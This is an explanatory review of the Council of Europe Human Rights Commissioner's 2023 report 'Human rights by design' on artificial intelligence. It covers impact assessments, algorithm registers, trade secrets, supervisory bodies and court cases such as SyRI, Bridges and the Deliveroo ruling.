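# "Human rights by design": the Council of Europe Human Rights Commissioner's 2023 report on artificial intelligence

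## What is the 2023 report, and what did it follow up?

*Human rights by design* is a set of recommendations to European governments on artificial intelligence (AI). Dunja Mijatović, then the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, published it on 9 May 2023. It follows up her first guidance to governments on AI, *Unboxing artificial intelligence: 10 steps to protect human rights* (below, the 2019 Recommendation), which came out on 14 May 2019.

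The Commissioner's main finding was that governments had acted on some of the 2019 advice, but that "the overall approach has not been consistent". Regulation centred on human rights was still missing in many areas, and public authorities tended to get involved too late. In her view, human rights law already applied to AI, but states often failed to enforce it.

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is separate from the European Union. In 2023 it had 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries and 19 others, such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Ukraine and Switzerland. All are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that protects rights such as private life, free expression and a fair trial. A person who believes that a state has violated the Convention can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national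 courts. The Court's judgments bind the state concerned.

The Council of Europe (1999) created the post of Commissioner in Resolution (99) 50 as an independent, non-judicial institution. The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly elects the Commissioner for a single six-year term, and Mijatović served from April 2018 to March 2024. Under Article 3 of the resolution, the Commissioner gives advice, identifies shortcomings in the law and practice of member states, and helps states to remedy them "with their agreement". Under Article 8, the Commissioner can also issue recommendations, opinions and reports. States must provide the information that the Commissioner requests, but no article obliges them to follow the advice. The Commissioner cannot take up individual complaints.

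When Mijatović writes that member states "should" do something, she is giving advice. Some of that advice restates duties they already have, such as the duty to provide an effective remedy, which Article 13 of the Convention imposes on every member state. Her suggestion that states consider collective lawsuits for people harmed by AI goes further, and a government may decline it. The report often puts both kinds of statement in the same paragraph, so readers need to check which is which.

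*Evaluation of the institution of the Commissioner for Human Rights* (Baker, 2024) examined the office's work from 2017 to 2023 through two surveys and interviews with 116 people. It found only isolated cases of governments changing their laws or behaviour after the Commissioner had intervened. Campaigners and national rights bodies benefited more, and some said that round tables Mijatović held in 2019 had brought the human rights side of AI to their attention. The office had 27 posts at the end of 2023 and no system for tracking whether states carry out its recommendations. These findings cover the office as a whole, so they give a reasonable idea of what to expect from the 2023 report but don't measure its effect.

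### The ten steps of 2019

The 2019 Recommendation is a short handbook for national authorities. It contains guidance under ten headings and a checklist of do's and don'ts. Under its stricter guidance, authorities should not use a system that cannot meet proper standards of transparency and accountability, and no system should be too complex for people to review.

| Step in 2019 | What it asks of states, in brief | Place in the 2023 report |
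|---|---|---|
| 1. Human rights impact assessment | Check the effects on rights before acquiring, developing or deploying a system | Chapter 1 |
| 2. Public consultations | Consult at least when buying a system and when assessing its impact | Chapter 4 |
| 3. Private sector | See that companies observe human rights standards | Chapter 2 |
| 4. Information and transparency | Let people know when AI plays a part in decisions that affect their rights | Chapter 3 |
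| 5. Independent oversight | Supervise systems independently and effectively throughout their life | Chapter 6 |
| 6. Non-discrimination and equality | Prevent discriminatory results | Introduction |
| 7. Data protection and privacy | Protect personal data and private life | Introduction |
| 8. Expression, assembly and association, and work | Take account of effects on public debate, protest and jobs | Introduction |
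| 9. Remedies | Give people a way to have violations examined and put right | Chapter 7 |
| 10. AI literacy | Spread knowledge of AI among officials, judges, police and the public | Chapter 5 |

Seven of the steps became chapters in 2023, in a new order, but the three on particular rights did not. Mijatović names those rights in the introduction as areas of special risk, then argues in the chapters that authorities should consider all human rights together. Her example is platforms' content moderation software. If it wrongly removes a post, it restricts free expression. The removal can also feed into software that screens job applicants, and a blocked account can cut a person off from the groups they belong to. An authority that checked only for effects on free expression would miss these other effects.

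The new arrangement suits that argument but makes the report less practical for some readers. An official who wants guidance only on discrimination will find remarks on it scattered across several chapters, and may do better to use the 2019 text. The 2023 report also replaces the checklist with fifteen recommendations at the end.

### How Mijatović gathered her evidence

Two outside experts, Nani Jansen Reventlow and Jonathan McCully, helped with the research and preparation, as they had in 2019. The report's sources are national laws and AI strategies, court judgments, regulators' decisions, academic studies and some press articles.

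Mijatović also exchanged views in March 2023 with 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights structures (NHRSs). NHRSs are a country's independent rights bodies, including human rights institutions, equality bodies (which deal with discrimination), and ombudsman institutions (which look into complaints about public authorities).

Each of the seven chapters includes one quotation from that exchange, with no name or country attached. Anonymity may have helped the participants speak freely, but it makes their statements hard to check. One of them said of AI that "in many countries, there are no legal safeguards at all", but readers cannot tell which countries the speaker meant. Taken literally, the remark also conflicts with Mijatović's position that existing human rights safeguards apply to every technology.

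The participants also had an interest in the outcome, because Mijatović proposes a role for NHRSs in six of the seven chapters and asks states to give them more resources and stronger powers. Their observations may still be right, since few people are better placed to know what goes unaddressed in their countries. However, the report describes no similar exchange with governments or AI companies, which might have disputed some of the findings. Government officials whom Baker interviewed felt that the Commissioner's publications in general sometimes leaned towards the views of civil society and took too little account of political obstacles.

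The report does not score individual countries, give a rule for choosing examples, or measure how far states had complied with the 2019 Recommendation. It names 19 of the 46 member states. Sixteen of these are in the EU, and the others are Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Four of the seven chapters use examples from the Netherlands, while the report does not mention Türkiye, Ukraine or the non-EU countries of the Western Balkans. Its general findings about "member states" therefore rest mostly on examples from western and northern members.

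The Commissioner's mandate may partly explain this. Under Article 5 of the 1999 resolution, the Commissioner's gathering of information must not turn into a general reporting system for member states. Without regular reports from 46 governments, a small office would have had to do a great deal of research to make a full comparison.

Examples collected in this way can still be useful. A public register of algorithms in Helsinki proves that a city can run one, and a judgment against a government shows that a harm was serious enough for a court to act. But the examples cannot show how common such registers and judgments are, or whether the 2019 Recommendation contributed to them. The report's Finnish case about automated loan decisions, for instance, began in 2017, two years before the Recommendation.

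Mijatović writes that no member state "appears" to have held a public consultation specifically on AI and human rights. The hedge is appropriate, because the report contains no account of how anyone searched for such consultations across 46 countries.

### What "human rights by design" means

The phrase "human rights by design" appears on the report's cover and in its page headers, but Mijatović never defines it. It is modelled on "privacy by design", the idea that engineers should build privacy into a system from the start instead of adding it afterwards. Ann Cavoukian, later the privacy commissioner of the Canadian province of Ontario, promoted that idea from the 1990s. The EU wrote a version of it into Article 25 of its 2016 General Data Protection Regulation, under the name "data protection by design and by default". Others extended the idea to human rights as a whole. The Australian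 Human Rights Commission, for example, was using the words "human rights by design" in its work on AI by 2019.

In her own text, Mijatović comes closest to the phrase "human rights by design" when she briefly mentions data protection by design as an encouraging initiative. It is clear enough from the chapters, though, that she means protection should begin when people first plan a system and continue for as long as they use it. The report calls this span the AI system lifecycle, which covers planning, collecting data, building and testing the model, putting it to use and withdrawing it. Harm can occur at any of these stages. For instance, a developer may violate people's privacy while collecting training data, before anyone has used the finished system.

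Several of the report's other terms describe what states and companies should do during that lifecycle:

- A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured check of how a system may affect people's rights. Mijatović wants public authorities to carry one out before they use a system and again afterwards.
- Human rights due diligence is the equivalent continuing work by a company to find, prevent and account for harm that it may do to human rights. The term comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles are not a treaty and do not bind companies directly.
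- An effective remedy is a real chance to have a violation examined, stopped and made good. Mijatović treats it as a necessary last resort, and warns states against releasing systems first and dealing with the damage later.

Mijatović judges all of this by existing human rights law rather than the ethical principles that many governments had adopted for AI, because states are legally bound by the law and its tests are well known. When a public authority interferes with a right such as the right to private life, it must have a basis in law (legality) and a legitimate aim. The interference must be needed for that aim (necessity), and the harm must not outweigh what the authority gains (proportionality). An authority that wanted to use software to look for suspected welfare fraud would have to meet each of these tests, just as it would if its staff searched the files by hand.

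Lane, however, argues in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that international human rights law on AI still badly needs clarification, especially on the responsibilities of the private businesses that develop AI. Lane thinks new AI initiatives can provide some of that clarity. The two views overlap, since Mijatović also asks for new legislation. But her confidence in existing standards is easier to justify for government departments, which the Convention binds through the state, than for software companies, because it applies to them only indirectly, through the state's duty to protect people from abuse by others.

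### The three obstacles

Mijatović groups her conclusions under three obstacles, which she regards as connected, and makes five recommendations under each.

1. States lack a comprehensive approach based on human rights. They regulate sector by sector and concentrate on a few rights, usually data protection and non-discrimination.
2. There is too little transparency. The public cannot easily find out where authorities use AI, and companies' trade secrets keep information even from courts and regulators.
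3. States show little initiative in using AI to strengthen human rights. They react to what companies develop, and so miss opportunities such as using AI to expose prejudice or to help more people take part in public life.

The third obstacle is the hardest to recognise in the report, where it appears under the heading "Initiatives to use AI for Strengthening Human Rights". The Council of Europe's press announcement, *Ensure human rights in the era of AI and unleash its potential*, describes it more plainly as a "lack of initiative" by member states. The five recommendations under this heading are varied. One proposes funding research into how AI could promote equality. Another would give courts and regulators the power to suspend systems and have unlawfully built ones destroyed, which has more to do with oversight than with new uses of AI.

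Mijatović believes progress has been slow because senior policymakers accept the idea, often encouraged by companies, that AI is too technical to control. She responds that most people are not car designers, yet societies manage to agree on production requirements and traffic rules. This comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only engineers can regulate AI. However, she cites no study or testimony from policymakers to support her explanation for the slow progress. Elsewhere in the report she gives a simpler possible reason, that many states were waiting for the Council of Europe and the EU to finish negotiating their own rules on AI.

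## What should be checked before an AI system is used?

Mijatović's procedure for a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) comes from the 2019 Recommendation. A public authority should:

1. Assess the system itself before buying or developing it. This covers more than the software. The authority also looks at how staff will collect the data and interpret the results, and whether people stay in control.
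2. Arrange an external review by an independent oversight body, researcher or auditor.
3. Set out how it will prevent or reduce any real risk of a violation. If it cannot do so, it should not use the system. If the system is already running, the authority should suspend it until safeguards are in place.
4. Publish the assessment in a form that people can find and understand.
5. Repeat the assessment at each new phase of the system's life.

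In the Council of Europe's 2023 report, Mijatović adds that the human rights impact assessment (HRIA) should be a separate, mandatory process that authorities carry out both before and after deployment, whatever the size of the company that made the system. She also restates a 2019 rule more broadly, saying that an authority should not buy or use another party's system if it lacks the information to assess that system properly, for example because the supplier refuses to share it.

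That rule is hard to apply to today's general-purpose AI. Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (IAMA), the Dutch government's HRIA tool, note that public bodies using generative AI almost always rely on an outside supplier's pre-trained model. They usually cannot know what data it was trained on or what bias it contains. On a strict reading, Mijatović's rule would keep most chatbots out of government offices. A more workable reading is that the authority needs enough information for the particular use. It can test how well a model summarises letters without seeing the training data, but it would need to know much more before letting the model help decide who gets a benefit. Mijatović does not say how much information is enough.

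Some evidence from practice supports her insistence on an early start. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) evaluated ten completed IAMAs for the Dutch interior ministry and interviewed the organisations that had supplied them. They found that an assessment could come too late for a meaningful discussion of why the organisation wanted an algorithm, because the algorithm already existed. Most of the organisations also thought the IAMA worked less well for algorithms already in use, so repeat assessments may need different questions.

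### A worked example: ranking housing applicants

A hypothetical city has 9,000 households waiting for social housing and 600 homes to allocate each year. Staff rank applicants by points for overcrowding, medical need and time on the list. A company offers software to do the ranking instead. The software, trained on ten years of the city's records, scores each household partly on need and partly on how likely it is to pay the rent. It uses data on income, past addresses and contacts with social services.

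The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, including the personal data in these files. It does not entitle anyone to a home from the city, but a city that allocates homes must do so without discrimination. The software has to pass all four tests of human rights law.

The first check is legality. The city needs a legal basis for the ranking and for its use of each kind of data. If local housing rules require officials to rank people by need, the city has no legal basis for ranking them by predicted rent payments, however accurate the predictions are.

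Next, the city must have a legitimate aim. Getting scarce homes to the people who need them most is legitimate, and avoiding unpaid rent may be too. But these aims conflict, since the poorest households may have both the greatest need and the most trouble paying. The city therefore has to decide which aim the software serves. In three of the ten assessments they studied, Blijden and colleagues could not tell what problem the algorithm was meant to solve. In four, the answer about its legal basis was incomplete.

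To judge whether it needs the software, the city could run it on last year's applications and ask experienced staff to review the cases where its ranking differs from theirs. If the software finds urgent cases no better than the points list does, the city doesn't need it. If it does better, the city should remove one type of data at a time and drop any that make no difference to the results, which might include the contacts with social services.

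The last test is proportionality. A family that the software ranks too low might spend two more years in a damp flat, and saving some staff time would hardly justify that. The software could also discriminate indirectly. Past addresses can act as a substitute for ethnic origin, so it could rank one ethnic group lower without using data on ethnicity.

The city may not have such data. The Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to a Dutch government letter to parliament, describes one way around this. In 2025 the government's economic forecasting bureau, the national statistics office and the agency that pays unemployment benefits developed a "selectivity scan", which links the agency's records to the statistics office's data on, for example, migration background and sex. The scan can reveal unequal results without giving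 the agency access to the sensitive data.

After these tests, the city should turn down the software as it is. It might accept a simpler version that adds up the existing points and flags missing documents, provided that a caseworker makes each decision and applicants can appeal. An outside reviewer should check that version before the city signs a contract, and the city should repeat the assessment after the first round of allocations. If the company will not disclose which factors determine the scores, the city cannot complete the tests and, under Mijatović's rule, should not buy the product at all.

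### Human rights law or ethics principles?

The city could instead have adopted a list of principles such as fairness, transparency and respect for human dignity. Mijatović objects that this approach makes human rights less central and weakens legal accountability. A court can rule against a city for violating people's rights, but failing to follow its own principles may bring only criticism. She accepts that the law may not protect every ethical value at stake, and she still sees a role for ethics alongside it.

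Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, also find that calls for ethical AI often give little practical guidance. However, their solution starts from human rights as moral values rather than legal rules. They want engineers to work with the people affected to translate each value into norms and then into design requirements. For example, engineers in one setting might interpret privacy as informed consent and implement it with an opt-in requirement. Aizenberg and van den Hoven point out that the resulting requirements can go beyond current law.

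The law is better suited to setting a minimum than to replacing ethical discussion. In the housing example, the city might be able to replace all its interviews with an online form without breaking the law. A discussion of values could persuade it to keep them, because some applicants will tell a caseworker about violence at home but would never write it on a form. Legal tests also need translating, since a programmer can't work out from the word "proportionate" what error rate to accept.

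Mijatović holds up the Dutch IAMA as an example of an assessment based on human rights. The organisations that Blijden and colleagues interviewed also used it to start an ethical conversation among their staff, and all of them succeeded, even where the written answers were poor. They said they had held such conversations much less, or not at all, before the IAMA.

Mijatović cites a 2022 Swedish study of how government agencies used AI as evidence that authorities neglect rights. According to her report, the agencies had some awareness of discrimination risks but did not consider them systematically in their risk analyses or when introducing systems. They considered "ethics and questions of integrity" instead.

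The report credits the study to Sweden's Gender Equality Authority, but its link leads to the website of the Equality Ombudsman, a different agency. "Integrity" may also be a mistranslation, because the Swedish word *integritet* often means privacy. If so, the agencies considered one human right and overlooked another, and the study would be evidence of narrow checks as much as of a preference for ethics.

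### Every right, or sector by sector?

Mijatović also criticizes checks that cover only certain sectors or rights. She welcomes pilot projects in areas such as health care, but wants states to extend them to policing, migration and social welfare.

A participant in the Commissioner's exchange with national human rights structures (NHRSs) warned that reducing the risk of gender discrimination may increase the risk of discrimination based on disability or ethnicity. Data protection law also offers little protection when a system uses no personal data. For example, software that chooses which buildings to inspect could use only building records and still neglect the poorest streets.

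But there is also a case for sector-specific rules. A medical regulator knows how to test a diagnostic tool and a banking supervisor understands lending, and both already have inspectors and legal powers. Narrow studies can be useful too. In 2019 Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency funded research to alert the authorities to the discrimination risks of algorithms. Mijatović cites it as a good example, although it covered only one area of human rights. She does not report its findings.

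The Danish Institute for Human Rights took a broader approach in 2020, with guidance and a toolbox for assessing how digital activities affect workers, local communities, consumers and others. The Council of Europe report states that a growing number of businesses and some public bodies have used this material. The report gives no figures and does not say whether any of them changed a product as a result.

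The ten Dutch assessments that Blijden and colleagues examined give a better idea of how difficult a broad check can be. Gerards and colleagues recommend a group of four to seven people, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. They suggest about five hours of meetings, plus time for legal research. That is a modest amount of work for an important system, but six of the ten assessments contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers. In the part on human rights, which the organisations found hardest, 35% of answers were incomplete. The six accompanying privacy assessments were all reasonable to excellent, which suggests that officials know data protection law better than the rest of human rights law.

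The sample is small. The ministry invited dozens of organisations but only five took part, possibly those with more interest in the subject or more confidence in their work. Typical assessments may therefore be worse.

These results support Mijatović's view that authorities focus too much on data protection. They also suggest that a legal duty to assess every right would produce a lot of poor paperwork unless officials got help. Blijden and colleagues recommend a short preliminary check to decide whether and when a full assessment is necessary, along with guidance for particular fields such as fraud and education. This seems a sensible compromise, because the preliminary check could cover all rights, so that no authority ignores one from the outset, and officials could concentrate on the systems that pose serious risks.

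### Did the Netherlands make assessments mandatory?

Mijatović wrongly says that in 2022 the Netherlands became the first member state to require public institutions to carry out a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) before they use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. She also wrongly says that the institutions must publish the results.

Her link leads to a parliamentary motion, *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2022), in which the two members asked the government to make the assessment mandatory and to require publication "where possible". Such a motion is a request and does not change the law. The report's other source is a news item from ECNL, a European civil society organisation. *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI* (2022) says the motion was adopted on 5 April 2022, and in it ECNL looks forward to the government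 putting the motion into practice.

A year later that had not happened. Parliament then adopted a second motion, by Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023), which noted that organisations still made little use of the IAMA and again asked the government for a mandatory assessment, this time for new high-risk algorithms in central government.

The government explained its position to the Senate in December 2025, in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Central government bodies had agreed among themselves in 2022 to assess the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems, using the IAMA or a similar tool. Beyond that, the ministry recommended the IAMA and encouraged publication. It was looking into a more binding duty for certain types of algorithm and promised to report back before the end of 2026.

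Later documents show no change. The ministry updated the IAMA in February 2026 and planned to encourage public bodies to use it, repeat the assessments regularly and publish them. In July the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat told parliament in its *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026) that the depth of assessments varied greatly in practice. It added that the EU AI Act's assessment duty, which is limited to high-risk systems, was still to come.

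The Netherlands is still a useful example because it had a detailed tool and strong early support in parliament. But it was Mijatović's only example of a mandatory human rights impact assessment (HRIA), and without it her report contains no evidence of how a legal duty works in practice.

### What companies should do

Companies develop most of the systems that authorities buy. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to remedies. Respecting human rights includes carrying out human rights due diligence, so the company in the housing example should test its software for discrimination before offering it to any city.

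States can explain how they will apply the Principles in a national action plan. According to the Council of Europe report, 21 of the 46 member states have such plans, but few of the plans explicitly address AI. Norway's refers to surveillance and military technology, and Switzerland's mentions working on international guidelines for digital technology. Luxembourg's does address the risks of AI, but appears to rely on data protection law to control them.

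This is weak evidence of neglect, because some of the plans were already several years old in 2023 (Italy's covered 2016 to 2021) and a state can regulate AI companies without mentioning AI in its plan. Still, the gap seems to have persisted. In 2026 the UN human rights office again called on states to require human rights impact assessments and independent audits, and warned that procurement rules may lack binding human rights standards, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

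Mijatović also warns that AI companies have asked for regulation partly in order to shape it, while playing down human rights. She wants states to consult the industry without letting it have undue influence. One participant from a national human rights structure complained that the voice of business is "overamplified in all AI discussions". The warning is reasonable, as companies have an interest in the rules that will bind them. But Mijatović doesn't point to any law that companies weakened, so readers cannot judge how much influence the companies had.

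### Asking and informing the public

Mijatović found no member state that appeared to have consulted the public on buying or deploying a specific AI system, although the 2019 Recommendation had asked for consultation at the time of purchase. Her positive examples all concern general policy. Ireland consulted the public, industry and researchers on its national AI strategy. Malta did so on a framework for ethical AI that includes respect for human rights among its objectives. Spain held two rounds of consultation on its Charter of Digital Rights, which has an article on AI.

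General consultations cannot replace specific ones. People who comment on a national strategy are unlikely to mention that a housing form has no space for a carer who stays overnight, but applicants would notice. Blijden and colleagues found that organisations often described an algorithm's effects from their own point of view instead of the citizen's, which is another reason to ask those affected. Mijatović recommends seeking out the groups most at risk, including children, accepting comments in forms other than writing, and providing for different languages.

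She also writes that the United Kingdom's *Guidelines for AI procurement* "establish an obligation to conduct public consultations". This is doubtful, because guidelines advise public buyers and do not by themselves create a legal duty. She also found no consultation on a purchase, and she should have been able to find at least one if British authorities had been under such an obligation.

People can contribute more if they understand the technology, which is partly why Mijatović asks for AI literacy programmes. The Netherlands launched a free online course on AI and ethics in October 2022, and Ireland has offered civil servants a certificate in AI since 2021. In her view, such courses mostly teach general concepts and cover too little human rights law. The Council of Europe's own course on AI and discrimination, run for national human rights structures in the UK and France, was an exception.

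In the Dutch assessments, officials had no shared understanding of terms such as "bias" and "representative", and their answers suggested that they thought good-quality data would be free of bias. That is a serious mistake in a case like the housing tool, where accurate records could still reflect years of unfair decisions. A general introduction to AI may not correct it, so officials who carry out assessments need specific training on these points.

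Mijatović hopes for AI that promotes equality, including systems that would help authorities identify those most in need, but she describes no working example. The Dutch selectivity scan is a modest step in that direction because, as well as testing algorithms, it can reveal unequal treatment when human staff select the cases. In the housing example, the city could use a similar method to examine its existing points list, even if it never bought the software.

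## Who can find out about an AI system, stop it and put harm right?

A family that loses its place in the queue because of the city's housing software cannot challenge the result unless it knows the software exists. Mijatović therefore asks authorities to tell the public about any AI system that helps make decisions that significantly affect people's lives. She also asks them to explain why they introduced it, what they gain from it, what risks it poses to human rights, and how many false positives and false negatives they expect.

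The Commissioner is right to ask for figures on both false positives and false negatives, because a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose software screens 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. It catches 80 and misses 20 (false negatives), but it also flags 495 honest claims (false positives). The authority could truthfully call the software about 95% accurate, even though 86% of the claims it flagged were honest.

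### Public registers of algorithms

Helsinki and Amsterdam opened public registers of their AI systems in September 2020, and Mijatović presents them as good practice. Wray (2020) reported in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* that Helsinki's first entries included chatbots and a system for managing library stock, and that Amsterdam's included software that monitors parking compliance.

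Six years later, the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* lists nine systems: the library system and eight chatbots, one of which is out of service. None of them decides who gets a benefit or a home, so the city has had little practice in explaining such decisions through the register.

Amsterdam merged its algorithm register into the Dutch national one on 1 January 2025, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). Parliament had requested the national register in 2021, and it held 675 descriptions of algorithms on the date of the merger. By 5 June 2026, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, Maastricht had joined but published none, and Gouda had not joined.

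These figures do not show how many algorithms are missing. In September 2025 the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2025) told parliament that it did not think a legal duty to register was appropriate for the time being. Central government departments had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year, and the ministry asked the government's audit service to check the quality and completeness of the entries.

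The UK government announced a pilot of its November 2021 Algorithmic Transparency Standard with several organisations. Mijatović wrongly writes that the standard "obliges the public sector" to provide more information about its algorithms. An advisory body had recommended a mandatory duty, but the government had not created one.

The UK government made algorithmic transparency records mandatory for central government on 6 February 2024, nine months after Mijatović's report. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The mandate does not cover local councils or police forces, although Mijatović had singled out law enforcement.

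The British duty is still a matter of policy, not legislation. The minister Ian Murray said in a parliamentary answer of February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026) that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives funds for a tool. He added that no single mechanism counts all the AI tools in use. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, put the number of published records at 125 in spring 2026. Controlling funding is a practical way to enforce the standard, but it works better for new purchases than for tools departments already have.

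Greece put transparency duties for public bodies into law in 2022. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, complained under that law in February 2026 about the pilot of a system that records traffic offences. It argued that the responsible service had not published the required information, such as whether it had assessed the algorithm's impact. The National Transparency Authority replied in April that it would not judge compliance until ministers had certified the system as fully operational. This is a weak result, because the law requires an impact assessment before a system starts operating.

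A Greek law of 2026 replaces those provisions. Every public body must now declare in a central register the AI systems it intends to use, along with each system's purpose, data and risk assessment, according to PwC's *New national framework for the implementation of the AI Act in Greece*.

### Trade secrets

A register describes a system in general terms. To find out whether the system harmed a particular person, a court may need details that a company regards as a trade secret. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is secret and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Mijatović wants courts, regulators and national human rights structures to be able to compel disclosure of information, including datasets and source code, and to take measures against anyone who refuses.

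Companies may reasonably fear that competitors will copy their work, and authorities may reasonably fear that people will learn how to cheat. These are reasons to keep information from the general public, but not from a judge who can examine it in confidence.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data. If the credit agency claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or court, which would decide how much she could see. The ruling meets much of Mijatović's demand within the EU, but only where a system processes personal data.

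The question of disclosure is easier when the state runs the software itself. In 2021 Poland's Supreme Administrative Court held that freedom of information law covered the algorithm that assigns cases to judges. When a government buys software, it can settle the question in advance. The UK government tells departments to make their expectations clear when they invite bids, and warns them not to apply the exemption for commercial information too broadly.

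Source code may be less useful than Mijatović assumes. The behaviour of a machine-learning system depends largely on numerical values learned from data, and reading the code will not reveal their effects. An investigator can often learn more by running the system on test cases, such as pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Disclosure powers should therefore include giving investigators access to test the system.

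Investigators also need to know what to ask for. The Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) announced a step-by-step method for equality bodies to identify the systems involved in a case, gather information about them and choose a remedy. Equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal worked on the underlying project for two years.

### Who should supervise AI?

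Mijatović recommends one or more supervisory authorities with full independence, adequate resources, and expertise in both technology and human rights. They should be able to investigate companies as well as public bodies, handle complaints, and suspend a system if they establish a violation. She accepts that a state may create a new authority or give the work to an existing one.

The Commissioner doubts that data protection authorities are enough to oversee AI systems. In her view, they rarely have the knowledge, technical expertise or mandate to deal with the full range of human rights, and they have no power over systems that don't process personal data.

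There is a good case for data protection authorities, and some of the Commissioner's own examples support it. Data protection law can address discrimination when personal data are involved. The Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for using a discriminatory algorithm, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a fraud blacklist. These authorities can also act quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

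Some governments have since built on this experience. The Dutch data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023, and its Greek counterpart is now responsible for supervising many high-risk AI systems and handling complaints about them. Such arrangements could work well if the authorities get a wider mandate and more staff. Otherwise, Mijatović's objection still applies. Her report also mentions that, according to the campaign group noyb, national authorities had left some of its complaints about large online platforms undecided for more than three years.

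Spain created a new body, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), which Mijatović expected to start work in late 2023. The government approved its statute in August 2023, and the agency began operating in A Coruña in 2024. Its president is the secretary of state responsible for digital policy and AI, a political appointee. The agency therefore lacks the full independence Mijatović asks for, especially when it has to investigate the government's own systems.

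AESIA's early work was largely guidance. In December 2025 it published 16 guides for organisations preparing for the EU's AI rules, based on a trial with developers of high-risk systems. The guides may help companies that want to comply, but they don't show how the agency would deal with a company that didn't.

### Halting or destroying a system

Mijatović also wants courts, regulators and national human rights structures to be able to impose moratoriums on systems, delete datasets, and destroy systems produced by unlawful data processing. EU data protection authorities already have some of these powers, since they can ban the processing of personal data and order its erasure.

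Destroying a trained model is more controversial. If a regulator deletes only the training data, the company keeps a model trained on them and continues to profit from the violation. But people may depend on the system, for example in a hospital, and only a small part of the data may have been unlawful. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said they could order the erasure of a model if it was not possible to erase the unlawful data alone and erasing the model was proportionate. That seems a sensible limit. NHRSs are a harder case because many can only advise or mediate, and a power to destroy property would change the kind of institution they are.

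### Six cases and what became of them

Mijatović's account of the 2020 Hague ruling contains a serious error. The case concerned SyRI, a Dutch government system that could link 17 categories of data from several agencies to identify people for fraud investigations. The Hague District Court (2020) noted that the state kept the risk model secret and had no legal duty to tell people that it had filed a risk report on them. In its summary of the judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the court said that the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and that the law therefore violated the right to private life.

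Mijatović adds that people received mistaken demands for large repayments, which ruined families. Those demands were part of the childcare benefits scandal, a separate affair in which the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. She also says the court referred to SyRI's discriminatory effects. But IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* points out that nobody could verify whether SyRI discriminated, because the state had not revealed how it worked.

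The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But the court refused to order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy the data, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reported that other public bodies began to review similar systems, but that the government intended to keep exploring risk models. Campaigners including Privacy First opposed a later data-sharing bill, which they called "super SyRI", but Parliament passed it in 2024.

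The British case of Ed Bridges, also from 2020, had a similarly limited effect. South Wales Police had used live cameras in public places to compare faces with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal ruled that the legal framework left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential, but the court held that the police still had a duty to check. However, the court rejected Bridges's argument that using the cameras was disproportionate, and police forces wrote new policies and kept using the technology.

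Three trade union organisations went to court in Bologna to challenge the system that Deliveroo used to rank its riders. Riders with higher scores could book shifts earlier, and those who missed a booked shift or cancelled it late lost points. The system took no account of the reason, so riders who were ill or on strike could lose points as if they had simply not turned up. In December 2020 the court ruled that this was indirect discrimination and awarded the unions €50,000. Deliveroo had by then stopped using the booking system. The following year, Italy's data protection authority fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million for how it handled riders' data.

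In February 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate six drivers. Mijatović dates the ruling to 2022, but the newspaper article she links to appeared in April 2021. It was a default judgment because Uber had not appeared in court, and the company said it had not known about the case. Mijatović also attributes such an order to a London magistrates' court, but that court dealt with a driver's licence, which the city's transport authority had revoked after Uber dismissed him.

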